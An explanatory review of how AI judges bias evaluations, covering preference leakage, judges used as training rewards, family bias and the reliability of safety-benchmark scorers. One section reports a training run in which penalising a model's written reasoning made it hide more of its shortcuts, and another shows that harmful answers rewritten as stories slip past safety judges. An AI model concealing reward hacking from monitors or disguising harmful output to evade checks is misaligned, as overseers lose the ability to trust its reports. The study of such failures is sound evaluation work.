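Li and colleagues compared models' ranks on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 Preview was the judge, with their ranks on LMArena, where people vote. Three sizes of Vicuna ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0 than on LMArena, while GPT-4 Preview itself ranked one place higher. The researchers take this as a sign that leakage can matter more than a judge's preference for its own answers.

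The evidence can't support that comparison. It compares three closely related models with just one, and the Vicuna models gained a combined four places in a list of 41. Rankings would differ by a few places anyway between two leaderboards with different questions and graders, and the analysis has no group of similar models without a GPT teacher to show how much movement is normal. The controlled experiments are a better reason to take leakage seriously.

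### Correcting the judge or replacing it

The mitigation test used human-labelled comparisons involving students of GPT-4, such as Vicuna and Alpaca. Li and colleagues measured "error bias", the percentage of pairs the favoured model should have lost but won, minus the percentage it should have won but lost. If GPT-4 gave the favoured model 30% of the pairs it should have lost and denied it 12% of the pairs it should have won, the error bias would be 18. Zero means the errors don't favour either side.

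| Method | Error bias |
|---|---|
| No correction | 17.8 |
| Prompt warning against self-preference | 18.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| One overall correction | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration, which estimates the bias on similar held-out comparisons and adjusts each verdict for it, was the only method that helped much. It needs held-out cases that resemble the new ones. Paraphrasing didn't help at all, although rewriting had lowered the leakage score in the earlier test. The two tests used different models, so the results may be compatible. But it is also possible that rewriting makes judges agree more with each other without making them agree more with people.

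It isn't clear that this test measured leakage. The main text describes pairs in which one answer came from a student of GPT-4. According to the appendix, the other answer in each pair came from GPT-4 itself, and the metric tracks GPT-4's advantage. In that case, the 17.8 would reflect GPT-4 favouring its own answers over its student's, which is self-preference. The fall to 7.3 is promising for calibration in general, but it is weak evidence that calibration fixes preference leakage.

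Choosing a different judge is simpler. *CoEval* (2026), a tool for ranking models, drops any judge from the same vendor as the model it is scoring. That rule would still allow the arrangement studied here, since GPT-4o could grade a Mistral model trained on its answers. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) excludes judges from both the teacher's and the student's model families. Its judges also grade against the source article and are not shown the teacher's answer, because using it as a reference would reward imitation.

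Excluding a student's teacher from judging works only if the developer knows which model the teacher was. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), most leading models may already have learned from one another, so the true teacher is often unclear. A judge from another company is less likely to share the student's style, but it still might.

Suppose the developer trained the new medicine chatbot on GPT-4o's answers and also used GPT-4o to find that dangerous answers had fallen from 6% to 3%. The leakage experiments tested which of two answers a judge preferred, so they don't show whether a judge would overlook its student's dangerous advice. The developer can check by giving the same stored answers to an unrelated judge and having pharmacists label those on which the two judges disagree. In the real case above, win rates of 55.1% and 36.8% mean that GPT-4o and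 Gemini disagreed on at least 147 of the 805 questions. Answers on which the judges agree can't show which judge is more accurate, but the pharmacists should also label a random sample of them, because both judges can miss the same danger.

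## Models tested by the judge that trained them, or by one from the same maker

In preference leakage, a teacher model influences a student through the answers it writes. A judge can also shape a chatbot without writing any of its training data, by scoring the chatbot's own attempts while a training program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the developer then uses the same judge for the final test, a good score may mean that the chatbot has learned medicine, or only that it has learned what this judge rewards.

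OpenAI published HealthBench in 2025 to measure how well chatbots handle conversations about health. Over 11 months, 262 physicians contributed to it. Each conversation has its own rubric, with positive points for what a good answer should contain and negative points for what it should avoid. A grader model decides which criteria an answer meets, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible. For the warfarin question, a rubric might give 8 points for naming the bleeding risk, 6 for sending the user to a pharmacist and −7 for encouraging the user to take the tablet. The answer that named the risk but said one tablet should be fine would earn 1 point out of 14, or 7%.

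Physicians set the criteria, so the grader only has to apply them. *Health-SCORE* (Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues, 2026) summarises how well GPT-4.1 did this on 60,896 examples. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians at least as well as the average physician did in five of the benchmark's seven themes. It ranked in the top half of physicians in six themes and never in the bottom third. This is good evidence for GPT-4.1, but it doesn't carry over to other graders. It also may not hold for answers from a chatbot trained to maximise the grader's scores.

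### How a rubric score becomes a reward

In a method called Rubrics as Rewards, the chatbot writes several answers to the same question, often eight. The judge reads each answer with the rubric and gives it a mark r, for example from 1 to 5. The training program then works out each answer's advantage:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the marks for that question's answers. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If four answers get a 4 and four get a 2, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. If all eight get a 4, the chatbot learns nothing from that question.

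A judge does damage when it is more generous to bad answers than to good ones. Scoring every answer one point too high would do no harm, because the formula subtracts the average. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, describe a question about whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required a clear statement that they should not, but the chatbot argued that they could. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gave this answer 1.96 out of 5, and GPT-4o-mini gave it 4.99. In four training runs with these two judges, GPT-4o-mini gave the higher score in 99.6% of the cases where they strongly disagreed.

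### The same answers under an unrelated judge

Liu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from Alibaba, on medical questions, keeping the rubrics the same and changing only the judge. Some copies learned from two judges, with a filter that ignored answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. The researchers graded all the copies on HealthBench's 3,931 English conversations using GPT-4o-mini, which had also trained some of them. They then regraded the same saved answers with Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash, which had trained none of them.

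| Judge used in training | Score from GPT-4o-mini (rank) | Score from GLM-5.3-Flash (rank) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o-mini | 36.35 (1) | 35.45 (1) | 0.90 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 34.68 (2) | 32.18 (3) | 2.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 33.89 (3) | 30.80 (4) | 3.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 33.81 (4) | 33.15 (2) | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o | 33.54 (5) | 28.47 (6) | 5.07 |
| Qwen3-235B | 30.95 (6) | 29.00 (5) | 1.95 |
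| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 29.64 (7) | 28.45 (7) | 1.19 |

Every score fell, so GLM is the stricter grader, and some of each drop reflects only that strictness. The three copies that learned from a single judge outside OpenAI fell by 1.3 points on average. The GPT-4o-mini copy fell by 1.8 points more than that average, and the GPT-4o copy by 3.8 points more.

Liu and colleagues describe the two rankings as similar, and their rank correlation is 0.86. But a developer choosing between DeepSeek and GPT-4o as a training judge would have seen a difference of 0.3 points in the first column and 4.7 in the second. The choice of conversations adds an uncertainty of about one point either way to each score in the first column, so the 0.3-point difference is effectively a tie and the 4.7-point difference is not. By the same standard, it is unclear whether GPT-4o really fell below Qwen3-235B.

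The largest drop was for the copy of the chatbot trained with GPT-4o as judge and examined by GPT-4o-mini, which share only a maker. A rule against using the identical model for training and testing would have allowed this pairing. The two judges may reward the same things, but these results can't establish that. They don't show how much the scores would vary if the researchers repeated the training, and GLM may happen to reward the same things as DeepSeek. No physician graded the answers. The regrading also left out the copy trained with gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model that would have been a useful further case. It didn't include the untrained model either, so we can't tell how much of each copy's improvement remained.

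Training with two judges helped in one case. The copy that learned from DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini stayed first and lost less than a point, but the copy that learned from Gemini and DeepSeek lost more than the copies that learned from either judge alone. Liu and colleagues also warn that filtering out disagreements could remove cases in which one judge correctly flags a safety problem that the other misses.

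The overall score hid a drop in scores on emergencies, which matter more for harm. On the 132 conversations that HealthBench classes as emergencies, the untrained model scored 38.1%. All seven trained copies for which Liu and colleagues give this breakdown scored 1 to 6 points lower, even when GPT-4o-mini did the grading. With so few conversations, any one of these drops could be chance, and the seven comparisons aren't independent because they share the same starting score. Still, a developer who looked only at the total would have reported better medical advice and missed that advice in emergencies might have become worse. Neither score measures how the advice would affect patients.

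Some of the improvement also depended on allowing long answers. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the copy trained with gpt-oss-120b scored 32.2%, compared with 25.7% for the untrained model. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, on a subset of 1,000 conversations, it scored 20.8%, below the untrained model's 26.6%. About 97% of its answers had reached 4,000 characters, roughly the lower limit, compared with 4% before training. Length doesn't explain the GPT-4o-mini copy's larger drop under GLM, though, because the DeepSeek copy wrote longer answers and lost less.

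### How independent was the second judge?

*Health-SCORE* seems to offer a more reassuring result. Yang and colleagues, at the healthcare company Optum, condensed HealthBench's physician-written criteria for one theme into 29 general ones, such as not inventing clinical details. A model selects the criteria relevant to each conversation, which serve as training rewards or as instructions in the chatbot's prompt. Qwen3-8B scored 0.34 on held-out conversations when trained with these rewards, compared with 0.28 when trained with a single generic rule about following instructions. Its answers also became shorter, so longer answers don't explain the higher score.

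To check that the gains didn't depend on GPT-4.1 as the judge, the researchers repeated an evaluation with o3. The context awareness score rose from 0.225 to 0.497 with GPT-4.1 as the judge, and from 0.223 to 0.491 with o3. Across all five aspects of quality, the gains measured with the two judges never differed by much more than 0.01.

But OpenAI made both judges and GPT-5, which wrote the answers. More importantly, GPT-5 received the new criteria only in its prompt, not in training, so the second judge never graded a model trained using the first. The criteria came from HealthBench's own rubrics, so the prompt contained roughly what the test would reward. Any judge that applied those rubrics competently should have given higher scores to answers written with that prompt.

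The trained models also did best on CSEDB, a Chinese benchmark with different clinical criteria. This is stronger evidence because it makes it less likely that they had merely learned HealthBench's rubrics. But Yang and colleagues generally used GPT-4.1 to grade against expert-written rubrics, so the CSEDB scores don't come from an independent judge either. Regrading the trained models' saved answers with a judge from another company, as Liu and colleagues did, would be a direct test.

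### Separating favouritism from quality

Family bias is a judge's tendency to score models from its own maker higher than their quality warrants. It doesn't require the judge to have trained anything. To allow for real differences in quality, *Play Favorites* compares each judge's scores with human scores for the same answers. In simplified form, its regression is:

judge's score = a + β × human score + γ (own answer) + λ (same family) + error

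The constant a accounts for a judge that gives every model high scores, and β measures how strongly the judge's scores follow the human ones. The term γ applies only when the judge wrote the answer itself. The term λ applies only when another model from the same family wrote it, and measures family bias, the extra score that remains after accounting for the other terms.

Suppose humans give a model family's answers an average score of 0.90 and other answers 0.80, while a judge from that family gives the same two groups 0.82 and 0.64. The gap is 0.10 for the humans and 0.18 for the judge. If β is 0.8, the difference in quality explains 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 of the judge's gap, and the remaining 0.10 is family bias.

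The researchers applied the regression to 5,364 answers from nine models, each rated by three trained annotators on up to six criteria. The biases of the GPT and Claude judges were small, but so were the differences between good models. A shift of 0.02 was about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for length or replaced the human scores with scores from judges in another model family.

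If the human scores are noisy, the regression underestimates β and counts some real quality as bias. In the example, a β of 0.4 would raise the estimated bias from 0.10 to 0.14. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was low, at 0.28, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Some of the apparent favouritism towards strong models could therefore be quality that the annotators missed. This is a less convincing explanation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's favourable scores for the much older Claude v2.

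Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, fitted a related model to GPT-4's verdicts on MT-Bench, without using human scores. They estimate GPT-4's affinity for OpenAI models at 0.411 on a logistic scale. At that level, an OpenAI model would get about 60% of the wins against an equally good model from another maker.

This estimate is hard to trust. If GPT-4 supplies all the verdicts, adding 0.4 to the ability of every OpenAI model and subtracting 0.4 from the affinity leaves every predicted result unchanged. The data then can't show whether OpenAI's models are better or GPT-4 favours them, and the split between ability and affinity depends on the fitting method, which tends to produce small values. Katoch and colleagues give no interval for the estimate. They also report that models from the judges' own makers moved up after the correction,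 although removing favouritism should have moved them down.

### Large bias in one benchmark, none in another

*UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects. The benchmark uses conversations from a Chinese AI assistant in which users had shown dissatisfaction with the original reply. Three judges compared new replies for 500 of these cases. The researchers had also trained a reward model on users' likes and dislikes. Its ratings roughly indicate which replies users would have preferred. The last column shows the percentage of each model's replies that the reward model rated as good across all 4,900 cases.

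| Models compared | Verdict of the first model's maker's judge | Verdict of the second model's maker's judge | Good replies according to the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.1 wins 81% | Gemini 3.1 Pro wins 84% | 37% and 57% |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.1 wins 83% | GPT-5.1 wins 58% | 37% and 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro wins 81% | Gemini 3.1 Pro wins 74% | 57% and 45% |

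In the first row, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro must have picked opposite winners in at least 64% of cases. They judged the same replies, so, as in the leakage experiments, the quality of the replies can't explain the disagreement. Hong and colleagues conclude that both judges favour their own families and that Claude Opus 4.7 underrates its own family.

The reward model's scores suggest a narrower conclusion. Like Gemini, the reward model rated Gemini's replies above those of both rivals, and Claude also preferred Gemini's replies to its own. Gemini showed little preference for its older relative, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which roughly tied with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7. The clearest case of family bias is GPT-5.2, which strongly preferred GPT-5.1 although the reward model rated GPT-5.1 lowest of the three. However, the reward model predicted users' reactions correctly only 77% of the time, and it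 learned from users of a single Chinese service.

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) found no material bias among judges toward models from their own maker, in a setting where such bias would have been more dangerous. It tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations with people at risk of suicide or self-harm. Clinicians wrote or revised the criteria for each conversation. Three judges, Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro, decided by majority vote whether a reply met each criterion. Meta made both the leading model, Muse Spark 1.2, and the most lenient judge, Llama 4 Maverick.

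The researchers therefore ran a leave-one-out test, rescoring each model's replies without the judge from its own family. A reply needs two votes to meet a criterion whether the panel has three judges or two, so removing a judge lowers scores even if no judge is biased, and lowers them further if the removed judge was lenient. To measure this effect, Rein and colleagues removed each judge in turn for 14 models that had no relative on the panel.

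| Model | Judge removed | Change in its score | Change for unrelated models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Llama 4 Maverick | −6.9 points | −7.6 points | +0.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | −6.3 points | −6.1 points | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.2 points | −2.3 points | +0.1 |

A clearly negative difference would mean that the judge had favoured models from its own family. None of the 11 models with a judge from the same family on the panel showed one. If the baseline had been the average of the three figures for unrelated models, −5.3, Muse Spark 1.2 would have appeared to lose an extra 1.6 points, as though Meta's judge had favoured it. A different panel with no Meta judge also ranked the same five models at the top, in the same order.

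Like the leakage score, leave-one-out tests can't detect a preference that all the judges share. Longer replies scored higher in *DistressBench*, and Muse Spark 1.2 wrote the longest, with a median of 747 words compared with 320 for the whole group. Adjusting for length moved it from first place to seventh. The adjustment may be too harsh, because naming a crisis line or working out a safety plan makes a reply longer, but it changed the ranking far more than removing any related judge did.

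The two benchmarks probably differ because they asked judges to do different things. In *UXBench*, judges chose the reply that would give the user a better experience, which leaves a lot of room for taste. In *DistressBench*, they answered yes-or-no questions about specific content. A test in the crisis study supports this explanation. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies that had failed a criterion and another model's reply that met it, without the rubric or the models' names. Asked which was better, the models mostly preferred their own reply and chose the other only about a third of the time. They didn't favor other models from the same maker, though. They chose those models' replies 28% of the time, compared with 34% for replies by other makers' models.

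The null result in *DistressBench* is also compatible with the small biases in *Play Favorites*. Unexplained differences between judges were typically about 1.6 points out of 100, so Rein and colleagues could easily have missed a bias of one or two points, but not one as large as GPT-5.2's. A detailed checklist and judges from several makers seem to be enough to prevent large family effects, but not to determine which of two models with close scores is better.

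### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Switching to an unrelated judge doesn't help if training changes what the judge can see. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a task. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

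Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would have reported a 61% improvement, but the behaviour did not improve that much. If the percentages are shares of all shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts before the penalty, the model openly discussed 89 and left 11 unmentioned. Afterwards it discussed about 35 and left about 20 unmentioned. The total would have fallen by a little under half, while the number left unmentioned nearly doubled. If the percentages are instead shares of all tasks, the total would have fallen only if the model had originally discussed a shortcut in more than 41% of tasks.

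Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The developer of the medicine chatbot could make the same mistake by penalising it whenever its reasoning mentions skipping a check for drug interactions. The chatbot might learn to run the check, or just to stop mentioning that it hadn't. The reasoning would look equally good either way, so the developer would have to use the system's logs to see whether the check had run.

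## Safety benchmarks rescored with other judges and with human labels

A safety benchmark consists of a set of risky prompts and a scorer that classifies each answer as harmful or not. For adversarial prompts, the result is usually an attack success rate, the share of prompts whose answers the judge labels harmful. This rate depends on the judge as well as the model, though companies and auditors often treat it as a property of the model alone. Even a judge that is unrelated to the model and never changes may use a different definition of harm from the people who read the score, or may be bad at recognising harm.

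### Five sets of prompts and five scorers

In November 2026, Khan and Hadfield-Menell measured the effects of the prompts and the scorer separately in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*. They took five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies and had 13 open models answer each prompt once. Each benchmark's scorer then graded the saved answers from all five benchmarks, which gave 25 combinations of prompts and scorer, only five of which the designers had intended. Because every scorer graded the same answers, any difference between their results must come from the scorer. Comparing sets of prompts under one scorer shows the effect of the prompts.

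The table shows how the five scorers graded the models' answers to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer taken from | What counts as unsafe | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | about 45% |
| HarmEval | An answer that raises an ethical concern | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 4 or 5 on a five-point scale of policy violation | about 29% |
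| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | about 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer flags so many responses that it can hardly distinguish one model from another, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of comparisons that depend on telling models apart. A model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points across scorers, compared with 9.9 points across prompts. But the scorer mattered more for only eight of the 13 models, and the researchers call the result, which was borderline significant, suggestive.

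The scorers probably mattered more because, as the table shows, they require different evidence of harm. JailbreakBench's scorer gave the most consistent rates across sets of prompts, which the researchers attribute to its strict rule. But it also flags few answers, so its rates have less room to vary. Consistent rates don't show that a scorer is accurate, since one that flagged every answer would also be perfectly consistent.

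Each scorer has its own judge model, instructions, scale and threshold, so this design can't show which of these differences matters most. Xinran Zhang's *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) changed only the instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' answers to the 400 prompts in HarmBench, another safety benchmark, using 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the judge prompts. One judge prompt gave GPT-4.1 and Kimi K2.5 the same rate, 3.9%, while another gave them 5.2% and 17.7%.

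Most of this instability came from copyright, the subject of a quarter of the prompts. The harmful rate for copyright moved by 39.6 points, compared with 5.4 or less in every other category. The six models' average moved by 12 points, and copyright accounts for roughly 10 of them. The rate for chemical and biological weapons moved by only 4.3 points, but that is still large relative to an average rate of 5.5%.

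New prompts can also change a model's rank a lot. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) kept the judge fixed and replaced a 2024 benchmark's prompts with more realistic ones. Scores fell by only 0.06 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but Kimi K2 dropped from 0.81 to 0.62, and from second to seventh among the 12 models whose own behaviour the judge assessed. Two others, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, got perfect scores because a filter blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The filter protects people who use the models through that route, but these scores don't show how the models themselves would have answered.

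### Specialised models moved most

Khan and Hadfield-Menell ranked the 13 models from least safe (1) to safest (13) under each combination of prompts and scorer. Gemma-2-IT always ranked between 11th and 13th, and two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals always ranked between first and fourth, so any of these benchmarks would have identified the extremes.

The models in the middle moved much more, especially those that developers had trained further for a particular field. WiroAI-Finance ranged over nine places, and Llama-Finance-8B and the medical model Meditron3 over six each. The medicine chatbot from the earlier examples would probably belong to this group, so its developer could make it look safer or less safe than its rivals just by choosing a different benchmark.

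### Why fraud scores agreed and privacy scores did not

If two benchmarks both measure privacy harms, they should rank models similarly on privacy. Each benchmark's privacy ranking should also be closer to the other's privacy ranking than to its own rankings for other harms. Khan and Hadfield-Menell tested this with rank correlations, where 1 means an identical order.

| Harm category | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
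|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Physical harm | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Financial advice | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Fraud passes the test by only 0.03, which means little with 13 models. The difference between 0.84 for fraud and 0.29 for privacy is more convincing. A model's privacy score on one benchmark poorly predicts its privacy score on another.

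The answers with the most disagreement between scorers help explain this. When a user asks how someone could exploit a data breach to find private information, some scorers penalise any substantial explanation and others only step-by-step instructions. On hate and politics, models often refuse and then explain why, and a scorer that checks for "ethical concern" may flag the explanation. A request for help with a scam leaves less room for interpretation, since the answer either helps or doesn't. The researchers also matched categories by name, so two sets of "privacy" prompts may cover different topics.

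*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar divide among six judges, which were more consistent on violence and crime than on automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most answers in the second group unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all, while the other judges accepted most of them. Medical advice raises the same question of whether a model should give it at all, which a developer has to settle in the rubric before comparing scores.

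### Human labels for answers that a judge had flagged

Comparing scorers with one another can't show which is right. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared scorers with human labels. The researchers gave 100 HarmBench requests to four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, both unaltered and with four kinds of automated attack. The StrongREJECT judge screened the answers, and people rated 6,642 of those it flagged on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Ratings of 3 and above counted as harmful.

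The paper reports 1,437 harmful answers (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but the percentages appear to be swapped, since 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The paper also says that each level of the scale has fewer answers than the level below it, so levels 1 and 2 must together hold at least 40% of them, which rules out a harmless share of 22%. People therefore confirmed as harmful only about one in five of the labelled answers that the StrongREJECT judge had flagged.

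Four other judges then graded a subset of 2,746 answers, half of them harmful according to the human labels. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53% and 57%, where guessing would get 50%. Accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the topic, and these effects interacted. On plain requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's own judge ranged from 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 58% on Gemma-27B's. Changing the threshold at which a judge calls an answer harmful would not have helped much, because the harmful answers hardly scored higher than the harmless ones.

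"Coin flip" describes the judges' performance on hard cases. One judge had already rated every answer in the test as harmful, so the test included few of the plain refusals that almost any judge would recognise. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested two of the same judges on a more ordinary set of answers, half of them harmful. HarmBench's judge was right 83% of the time and Llama Guard 3 92%. The human labels in the coin-flip study also counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even when its instructions would have failed, so a judge that looked for usable information would have disagreed with the labels on those answers.

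Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously but people disagreed with them, and when three judges were all wrong about an answer, the fourth usually was too. Accuracy rose to 70% when the researchers kept only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge. They chose those requests using the same labels they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be smaller on new answers. A benchmark limited to such requests would also leave out the subtler harms.

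### Harmful answers retold as stories

A model's style can change a judge's error rate even when the content stays the same. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 answers as bullet points, news reports or stories. A human annotator labelled the rewritten answers without seeing the judges' verdicts and agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful answers each judge missed.

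| Judge | Original answers | Retold as stories |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 2 | 1 |

HarmBench's judge detected 44 harmful answers before the rewrite and 32 afterwards. If a new version of a chatbot only adopted this style, its measured harm could fall by about a quarter with no change in the content of its answers. After the rewrite, Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer harmful answer but wrongly flagged more harmless ones. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate. The sample is small and the judges are old, but a developer can repeat this test cheaply with a current judge.

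Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the HarmBench and StrongREJECT judges on about 5.27 million answers. The gap between the attack success rates from the two judges varied by up to 24% across models, even though all the models derived from Mistral 7B. They recommend reporting results from more than one judge and having people check about 100 answers for each new attack or defence.

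### Correcting a success rate for false alarms

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses human checks to correct the reported rate. Precision is the share of flagged answers that people confirm as harmful, and

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

Suppose a judge flags answers to 60 of 100 prompts, for a reported success rate of 60%. If people confirm half of those, the judge's precision is 0.5 and the corrected rate is 30%. If the precision is estimated from 100 checked answers, it is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the corrected rate could plausibly be from 24% to 36%.

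In one of the study's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction. That attack generates many answers to each prompt, up to 10,000 in this study, and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. Every extra answer is another chance for a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, a set of 1,000 harmless answers would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time. Two chatbots' success rates are therefore comparable only if the testers made the same number of attempts on each.

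The precision correction removes false alarms but doesn't add harmful answers that the judge missed. If 10 of the 40 unflagged answers in the example were harmful, the true rate would be 40%, not 30%. The coin-flip study can't estimate how many harmful answers the judge missed because people labelled only flagged answers. The researchers did this to save money, since most unflagged answers were refusals.

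The missing labels matter little for some judges and a great deal for others. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents that remember earlier tasks, a person labelled all 855 answers in one test, including those the judge had not flagged. The other column uses the invented medicine chatbot from the introduction to kappa.

| | Agents with memory | Medicine chatbot |
|---|---|---|
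| Flagged by the judge | 287 of 855 (33.6%) | 60 of 1,000 (6%) |
| Flagged and harmful | 175 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Rate after precision correction | 20.5% | 2% |
| Harmful according to people | 20.7% | 8% |

The agents' judge missed only two harmful answers, so the corrected rate is almost exactly right. The chatbot's judge missed 60 of the 80 dangerous answers, and there the correction moves the estimate further from the true rate.

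*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a fuller correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of harmful answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of harmless answers that it does not flag. For the chatbot, these are 25% and 95.7%, and the formula gives the correct 8%. But estimating sensitivity and specificity requires human labels for unflagged answers too.

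*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the corrected rate becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which happens when a judge is weak. For a judge no better than a coin flip, the denominator would be zero. If the developer's estimate of the chatbot judge's specificity were off by one percentage point, the corrected rate would be 3% or 12% instead of 8%. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge with low sensitivity that reported no failures, and concludes that such a result gives no information about the true rate.

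Developers can't apply the same correction to every judge, because judges err in different directions. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that their judges tended to flag safe answers. The evaluator in *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) mostly made the opposite error, missing 74 answers that people had labelled harmful and raising 10 false alarms.

Human labels also contain errors. When reviewers for the leaderboard relabelled those 84 answers without seeing the earlier verdicts, they agreed with the evaluator on 18. But they rechecked only the disagreements, and such a review can raise an evaluator's measured accuracy but never lower it, because it can't find cases where the evaluator and the first labeller made the same mistake. Also rechecking a random sample of the agreements would have been a fairer test.

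### Weighting failures by how often people ask

Even a perfectly judged failure rate describes the benchmark's mix of prompts, which may be very different from what users ask. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks from January 2026, proposes an adjustment:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into the category. The paper takes it from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and applies it to the refusal rates of Claude 3 Haiku, an old model.

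| Category | Benchmark prompts refused | Share of real queries | Expected non-refusals per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

These figures follow the paper's appendix because its main table swaps some of the values for violence and sexual content. The refusal rates differ by at most 17 percentage points, but the expected frequencies differ by a factor of about 1,000.

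The researchers acknowledge that the estimates are rough, since WildChat's users may not be typical. Real queries in a category may also be milder than the benchmark's prompts. A more serious problem is that the formula counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a failure, even though someone who mentions self-harm may need a supportive answer and a refusal could be worse. Any errors by the judge that measured the refusal rate also carry over into the estimates.

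Weighting by use can reverse a conclusion about whether harm is falling. In the earlier example, a chatbot's rate of dangerous answers halves while the number of questions about medicines triples. The table assumes 100,000 questions a month, with the share about medicines rising from 10% to 30%.

| | Old chatbot | New chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about medicines | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Dangerous answers | 6% | 3% |
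| Dangerous answers per month | 600 | 900 |

If the failure rate halves, the total number of failures falls only if use less than doubles. This assumes that the failure rate in tests matches the rate in real conversations, which some developers can measure directly.

A higher total doesn't necessarily mean people are worse off, because they might otherwise have asked the extra 20,000 questions elsewhere. If another source would have given dangerous answers to 6% of those questions, people would have received 1,200 dangerous answers from it and 600 from the old chatbot. Moving everyone to the new chatbot would then halve the total, from 1,800 to 900. If they would have asked a pharmacist instead, the new chatbot could make things worse.

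The same review gives a more realistic case, using scenarios in which teenagers disclose a suicide attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both responded inadequately 12.5% of the time. The researchers estimate that the potential burden of harm is about 14 times larger for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. This estimate can help identify where an improvement would help the most people, but it gives a teenager no reason to choose one model over the other. It also relies on assumed patterns of use and does not count teenagers actually harmed.

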